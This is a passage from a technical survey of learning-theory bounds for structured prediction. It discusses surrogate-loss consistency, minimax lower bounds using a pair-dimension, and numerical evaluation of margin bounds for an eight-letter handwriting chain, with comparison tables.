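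The constant is only 2, but the loss is a sum over all possible outputs. For eight-letter words and Hamming loss, the similarities add up to 26⁷, about 8 billion. To guarantee an excess Hamming loss of at most 0.1, the sum must come within 0.0025 of its minimum, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per unit of weight.

The theorem also assumes that the class is symmetric, meaning the model can set each output's score independently of the others, and complete, meaning each score can take any real value. The handwriting chain is not symmetric, because changing the first letter changes a word's score by an amount that does not depend on the eighth letter, which prevents its 209 billion scores from varying independently. A class that caps the length of the weight vector, as the margin bounds require, is not complete. So these theorems on the surrogate gap and the margin bounds on the sampling gap never apply to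 the same class of linear models.

### Linear-core surrogates

Smooth surrogate losses are easy to minimise, but their comparison inequalities usually bound the excess task error by a multiple of the square root of the excess surrogate loss. The hinge loss has a linear inequality, but its kink makes it harder to minimise. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) combines the advantages of both by using a straight line of slope −1 for margins up to 1 and a smooth tail, such as that of the logistic loss, for larger margins.

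For two classes, a low loss does lead to a low error rate. Suppose the better class has probability (1 + t)/2 and its score leads the other's by u, where u is between −1 and 1. The expected loss is then a constant minus tu. A wrong prediction has a lead of zero or less, so its expected loss is at least t higher than that of a lead of 1. It also raises the error rate by t, so the excess error is at most the excess loss.

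For structured losses, Mohri and Zhong apply this function to each output's score margin over every other output, weight the results by similarity to the correct output, and sum them. They prove that for a symmetric and complete hypothesis class, the excess task loss is at most the excess surrogate loss, apart from the minimizability gaps.

The proof has an error, and the theorem fails for three outputs. The proof relies on one set of scores achieving the best lead for every pair of outputs, but it finds each of those leads separately. Leads have to add up, so if "tin" leads "tug" by 1 and "tug" leads "hog" by 1, then "tin" leads "hog" by 2, even if the best lead for that pair is barely above 1.

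Take exact-match loss, the logistic tail and probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. While the three scores are within 1 of each other, the expected surrogate loss is a constant minus

$$0.02(h_1-h_2)+0.06(h_1-h_3)+0.04(h_2-h_3).$$

Scores of 1, 1, 0 make this expression 0.10, and scores of 1, 0, 0 make it 0.08, so a tie between the two most likely words is better than a clear lead for the best one. At the true minimum, which uses the smooth tail, the best word leads the next by only 0.33. Scores that put the wrong word marginally ahead can come within 0.0048 of the minimum surrogate loss, although their excess task loss is 0.02. With probabilities of 0.355, 0.345 and 0.30, the excess task loss halves to 0.01, but the excess surrogate loss falls to a quarter, 0.0012. The excess task loss therefore scales as the square root of the excess surrogate loss, which the construction was meant to prevent.

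The method is fast in practice, regardless of the error in the proof. The sum has too many terms to compute, so training estimates its gradient from randomly sampled outputs. On part-of-speech tagging with the tag set artificially enlarged to 4,000, a linear-core model reached 83% accuracy in 4.5 seconds, 17 times faster than a conditional random field built on the same neural network. Tests like this measure speed and don't show how close the method comes to the best possible loss.

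### When decoding is approximate

All of these guarantees assume that the program finds the output its rule specifies, but the regression approach still gives a bound when decoding is slightly suboptimal. If decoding returns an output whose estimated loss is within δ of the smallest, the last term in the derivation above is at most δ instead of zero, so the excess task loss grows by at most δ.

In their main ranking experiment, Ciliberto and colleagues predicted how 300 people would order 1,682 films after training on 643 other people. Exact decoding is NP-hard for this loss, so they used an approximate algorithm. Their method had a ranking loss of 0.396, compared with 0.430 for the next best method and 0.451 for a structural SVM. The theorem would cover this result only if δ were limited. A general guarantee for the approximation would need to bound the additive error in the estimated loss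 of each ranking.

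## How tight are the bounds, and can they be computed?

A bound can be tight in rate or tight in number. It is tight in rate if someone has proved a matching lower bound, so that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor. It is tight in number if its value on a real dataset is close to the measured error. Larsen and Schalburg's margin bound for two classes is tight in rate, but they give no value for its constant, so nobody can tell whether it is tight in number.

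### A lower bound that covers every algorithm

Bello and colleagues proved a lower bound for factor graphs in their 2019 preprint. They assume that every part takes one of two values, that every factor covers one or two parts, and that the loss is the number of wrong parts rather than the fraction that are wrong. For handwriting, the first assumption means an alphabet of two letters, such as n and u.

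Their bound depends on a new dimension, which Bello's thesis calls the pair-dimension. For two linked parts, with all the others held at 0, a class of predictors shatters a set of inputs if it can assign the value pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 to those inputs in every combination. The pair-dimension D is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, over all linked pairs.

The excess loss of an algorithm is its expected number of wrong parts minus that of the best predictor. For every γ between 0 and 1/3, and for m ≥ D ≥ 2, every algorithm faces some distribution on which its excess loss, averaged over training samples, is at least

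$$\frac1{81}\,\min\left(\frac{D-1}{\gamma m},\ \sqrt{\frac{D-1}{m}}\right).$$

Here γ measures how predictable the parts are. In the hard distributions, each uncertain part takes its likelier value with probability at least (1 + γ)/2. The proof makes the likelier values hard to learn by using labels that are almost random.

1. Take D inputs that the class shatters. Give D − 1 of them a small probability p each, and give the rest of the probability to the last one, whose parts are always 0.
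2. Choose two secret bits for each of the D − 1 inputs. The two linked parts take the exact opposite of the secret pair with probability (1 − 3γ)/4, and each of the other three pairs with probability (1 + γ)/4. Each part then matches its secret bit with probability (1 + γ)/2.
3. The best predictor returns the secret bits. A wrong bit adds γ to the expected loss whenever its input appears.
4. The learner sees each of these inputs about pm times. Detecting a bias of γ takes about 1/γ² observations, but Bello and colleagues set p = 2/(27γ²m), which allows only 2/(27γ²). By Assouad's lemma, a standard result about guessing many bits at once, every learner then gets at least a sixth of the 2(D − 1) bits wrong on average for some choice of bits.

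The excess loss is pγ times the number of wrong bits. In the proof, rounding the learner's predictions to the nearest set of secret bits loses a factor of 2, which leaves (D − 1)/(81γm).

For the square-root term, the proof sets γ to √((D − 1)/m). This exceeds 1/3 unless m is at least 9(D − 1), so the argument does not cover the smaller samples that the theorem allows. The proof also puts 93% of the probability on the last input, which gives the learner no information. Spreading all the probability over the other D − 1 inputs and setting γ to √((D − 1)/(24m)) fixes both problems. The square-root bound then holds for every m ≥ D, and its constant improves from 1/81 to about 1/20.

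The result is numerically far from tight. A reader that chooses between two letters, using 128 pixel weights shared by all eight positions, can label any 127 linearly independent images in every possible way. That is enough for two images in each of 63 words and one image to fill the other positions, so the pair-dimension is at least 63. With 600 words, the theorem gives an excess of at least 0.004 wrong letters per word, or 0.016 with the better constant, whereas the 26-letter readers in the experiments misread about 1.5 letters per word.

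The pair-dimension is at most the smallest of four VC dimensions, one for each pair value, where each is the VC dimension of the yes-or-no question of whether the predictor returns that pair. Bello and colleagues state that the two are equal, but the pair-dimension can be much smaller. Arrange the four pairs in a ring, 00, 01, 10, 11, and take every predictor that uses only two neighbouring pairs. On n inputs, all four VC dimensions are n, but the pair-dimension is 1 because no predictor gives 00 to one input and 10 to another. Large VC dimensions therefore don't guarantee the large D that a lower bound needs. For linear scores, one can find D directly, as in the two-letter example.

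The published version, *Minimax Bounds for Structured Prediction Based on Factor Graphs* (2020), describes its models as general factor graphs.

### Which factors are unavoidable?

For linear scores on n input features, Bello and colleagues point out that their lower bound and the upper bound of Cortes and colleagues both grow like √(n/m). The bounds match only in n and m. The lower bound uses two values per part and two parts per factor, so d is always 4 and the bound can't show whether growth with d is necessary. It also doesn't depend on the number of factors, |F|, because only two parts are uncertain.

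When the loss counts wrong parts, the bound must grow with the length of the output. If every word repeats one letter image l times, reading words is an ordinary classification problem with m examples, and each misread word has l wrong letters. The classical lower bound for classification is therefore multiplied by l. A pairwise chain has about l factors, so the |F| in the upper bound has the right order in this extreme case.

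The upper bound of Cortes and colleagues limits the gap between the expected loss and the training margin loss, whereas the lower bound concerns the gap between a learner and the best predictor. In the hard distributions the labels are nearly random, so the training margin loss is large, and the upper bound on the expected loss would be high even with a small complexity term.

Multi-class theory has several kinds of lower bound. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) describes one, under which every algorithm needs on the order of d_N/ε² examples to come within ε of the best predictor, where d_N is the Natarajan dimension. The corresponding upper bound depends instead on the graph dimension, which can be infinite for learnable classes.

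Lei and colleagues' 2017 paper on multi-class bounds has a narrower lower bound, which applies to one step of their proof. They list one feature vector per example and class, and bound the complexity of linear functions on that list from above and below. For n vectors of length r and weights of length at most Λ, the complexity lies between Λr/√(2n) and Λr/√n. The bound in that step can therefore be tightened by at most a factor of √2, but this doesn't rule out a better proof that avoids the step, or a learner that needs fewer examples.

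Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) bears more directly on structured outputs. Suppose weights of length B separate every correct output from the others by a margin of 1, and no feature vector is longer than 1. For an error rate of ε, the perceptron then needs on the order of

$$\frac{B^2\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, whatever the number of outputs N. For some feature maps, however, a method that picks an arbitrary member of the class that fits the training data needs on the order of (B² ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. Roughly, a rule with error rate ε survives m examples with probability e^{−εm}, so if there are N such rules, one of them probably survives until m reaches about ln(N)/ε. For eight-letter words, ln N is 26.

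This partly answers a question that Mustafa and colleagues left open, whether the logarithm of d in their high-probability bound is an artefact of the proof. Their bound has to hold for every weight vector, including those that fit the data by chance. With a single factor, d equals N, and the result of Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz suggests that a bound of this kind can't avoid the logarithm in general. A bound for the chain might still avoid it, because the chain's feature map is much more restricted.

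Another limit remains even when the model is known and there is nothing left to learn. *Tight Error Bounds for Structured Prediction* (Globerson, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2014) studies a known graph with noisy evidence about each part and each link. It shows that the lowest achievable Hamming error depends on the shape of the graph, and that a large error is inevitable on a path. A path has only one route between any two parts, so one misleading link can make the labels on one side wrong relative to those on the other. In a grid, evidence from other routes can correct this. A chain over letters is a path, so it avoids this problem only to the extent that the individual images are clear.

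### The bounds at 600 words

Two of the high-probability bounds have explicit constants and cover any bounded loss, so we can evaluate both for the handwriting chain. We take m = 600, |F| = 7 and d = 26² = 676, with the weight limit Λ, the feature length r and the margin level ρ all equal to 1. The greatest possible loss is also 1.

For Cortes and colleagues, the complexity term is

$$\frac{4\sqrt2\,\Lambda r|F|}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac dm}=5.66\times7\times\sqrt{\frac{676}{600}}=5.66\times7\times1.061\approx42.$$

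For Mustafa and colleagues, the logarithmic factor comes first:

$$\tilde L=\ln 600\times\sqrt{\ln\big(2\cdot600\cdot676\cdot7\,[8\cdot600\cdot7+3]+1\big)}=6.40\times\sqrt{25.97}\approx32.6.$$

The complexity term is then

$$\frac{288\,\Lambda r|F|}{\rho\sqrt m}\,\tilde L=\frac{288\times7}{24.5}\times32.6\approx2{,}700.$$

The table sets these values beside simpler tasks with the same settings.

| Task | Bound | Complexity term at 600 examples | Examples needed for a term of 1 |
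|---|---|---|---|
| Telling n from u | Koltchinskii and Panchenko | 0.16 | 16 |
| Reading one of 26 letters | Cortes and colleagues | 1.2 | 832 |
| Reading eight-letter words | Cortes and colleagues | 42 | 1.06 million |
| Reading eight-letter words | Mustafa and colleagues | 2,700 | 177 billion |

The 1.06 million is 32 × |F|² × d, or 32 × 49 × 676. The 177 billion words required are almost as many as the 209 billion possible, partly because Mustafa and colleagues start the entropy integral at a scale of 1/m for convenience. Starting it at the best scale cuts the requirement to about 3.4 billion words.

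The logarithmic bound is smaller than the square-root bound only when d is in the millions, which requires factors over five letters. An eight-letter word contains four such factors, each with 11.9 million configurations. The square-root bound is then about 3,200 and the logarithmic bound about 1,800.

Setting every norm to 1 is not entirely arbitrary, because it makes Λr close to its value in the idealised task. There, weights of length 0.64 give every word of eight different letters the required margin for Hamming loss, and feature vectors have length at most √2, so Λr is 0.90 and the term of Cortes and colleagues is 38.

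With ρ = 1, the version of their bound that counts wrong letters and divides by l has a complexity term of 5.3 for the chain, which falls below 1 at about 16,600 words. But this version requires a stricter margin, and meeting it in the idealised task takes a weight vector eight times as long, which brings the complexity term back to 38.

Removing d does not solve the problem either, because with the chain's other settings unchanged the term would still be 5.66 × 7/24.5, or 1.6. Replacing |F| with the true length of a whole word's feature vector, as Mustafa and colleagues' stability bound does, helps more. In the idealised task, for words of eight different letters and without link features, that length is √8 and the added term is 0.42, with the same constant, 4√2, that produced 38. However, the 0.42 holds only on average over training samples, for a learner that knows the right penalty strength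 in advance.

### Against the measured error

With 600 training words and linear features, the max-margin Markov network misclassified about 19% of letters. The complexity term of 42 is more than 200 times that error rate, even before adding the training loss. An ordinary test set gives a much tighter bound. If the 19% came from a single test set of 5,500 independent words, Hoeffding's inequality would put the expected Hamming loss below 0.207 with 95% confidence.

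Much of this gap comes from loose proofs, but some of it is inherent in guarantees that must hold for every distribution. For the letter reader, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's bounds put the Natarajan dimension of linear classifiers between 127 × 25 = 3,175 and 128 × 26 = 3,328, if pixels may take any shade of grey. The guarantees must therefore cover a distribution in which each word repeats a single image eight times, with the image drawn at random from 3,175 that the class shatters, each with two possible letters.

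After 600 words, the probability that a new word shows an image the learner has never seen is 0.83. The learner can only guess between the two letters for such an image. Its Hamming loss, averaged over all the ways of assigning the letters, is therefore at least 0.41, although some reader in the class makes no mistakes. So a guarantee based only on the number of weights cannot fall below 0.41 at 600 words, whereas the real readers had a loss of 0.19. To be useful, a bound must depend on a favourable property of the data, such as a wide margin.

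Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz also prove that the Natarajan dimension of a linear model is at most its number of features, even if every complete output counts as a separate class. The chain's dimension is therefore at most 4,004, even though there are 209 billion possible words.

### The approaches side by side

The table lists the main guarantees, leaving constants and some logarithms out of the dependence column. Only the margin bounds of Cortes and colleagues and of Mustafa and colleagues apply to any bounded loss, to the ordinary predictor that picks the highest-scoring output, and to the training sample at hand. Both grow with d. Li and Liu avoid explicit growth with d only by adding assumptions about the class.

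| Approach | Loss covered | Predictor covered | Dependence on m, l and d | Form of guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins, margin bound | Exact match | Highest-scoring, linear | √(l ln k / m), times the feature norm | High probability | Wide margins |
| Taskar and colleagues | Hamming | Highest-scoring, pairwise | √(ln(mlk) / m) | High probability | Margin grows with each wrong part |
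| McAllester | Any bounded loss | Randomised, linear | 1/√m, with no d | High probability | Margin grows with feature differences |
| Zhang, summed penalties | Exact match | Highest-scoring, linear | 1/m, with no d | Average over samples | Separable data |
| Cortes and colleagues | Any bounded loss | Highest-scoring, any factor graph | \|F\|√(d/m) | High probability | Margin grows with the loss |
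| Mustafa and colleagues, covering | Any bounded loss | Highest-scoring, linear | \|F\|√(ln d / m) | High probability | Margin grows with the loss |
| Mustafa and colleagues, stability | Any bounded loss | Highest-scoring, linear, with a weight penalty | 1/√m, with no d | Average over samples | Convex loss, well-chosen penalty |
| Li and Liu, fast rate | Smooth surrogates of the margin | Highest-scoring, linear | \|F\|² ln d / m | High probability | Training loss near zero |
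| London and colleagues | Hamming | Randomised, or linear after derandomising | 1/√(ml) | High probability | Weakly dependent parts, shared weights |
| Boll and Schnörr | Average over parts | Randomised | Up to 1/√(ml) | High probability | Data from a map with limited influence between parts |
| Daumé and colleagues (SEARN) | Any bounded loss | Step by step | l ln l times the classifiers' cost | No sampling term | Good initial policy, accurate classifiers |
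| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | Total cost per step | Step by step | l times the error rate on the policy's own prefixes | High probability | An expert to consult, a no-regret learner |
| Foster and colleagues (log loss) | Any bounded total loss | Step by step | 1/m, with no l for Hamming loss | High probability | Class contains a deterministic expert |
| Miao and Rao | Exact match | Lowest-loss output | Summed loss of l parts, plus √(l/m) | Average over samples | Ordered labels or weak links |
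| Ciliberto and colleagues, whole outputs | Any loss on a finite output set | Regression, then decoding | m^(−1/4) | Excess over the best predictor | Kernel can represent the true relation |
| Ciliberto and colleagues, local parts | Losses that split over parts | Regression on parts, then decoding | Up to (ml)^(−1/4) | Excess over the best predictor | Local, weakly correlated parts |
| Nowak-Vila and colleagues | Any loss on a finite output set | Highest-scoring after max-min training | 1/√m, times k for Hamming loss | Excess over the best predictor | Kernel can represent the ideal scores |

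Few of the bounds in these rows can be computed for a real training set. Several, including those of Taskar and colleagues and of Li and Liu, have unspecified constants. Others depend on quantities that the learner doesn't know, such as the strength of the dependence between letters or the length of the best weight vector. Collins's mistake-counting bound is easy to compute but requires weights that fit every training word. McAllester's can be computed for the chain but becomes vacuous before the weights can separate more than a few letters.

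That leaves the margin bounds of Cortes and colleagues and of Mustafa and colleagues. For the chain, the Viterbi algorithm can compute the training term in these bounds under Hamming loss, as it can for McAllester's.

Cortes and colleagues also let the user estimate the complexity from the data instead of using the worst-case formula. When the length of the weight vector is limited, the user multiplies the feature vectors by random signs, adds them up and measures the length of the sum. The estimate depends on the average squared length of the feature vectors rather than the maximum, so it gives a tighter bound when most images have fewer black pixels than the darkest one.

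For the chain with factor scores between −1 and 1, their concentration lemma allows this estimate to deviate from its average by about 1,400, so applying the lemma directly to the estimate would make the bound useless. They avoid this by applying concentration to the loss instead, which raises the final term only from 0.05 to 0.17. The user can also choose the margin level after seeing the data, which adds about 0.05 for ρ = 0.1.
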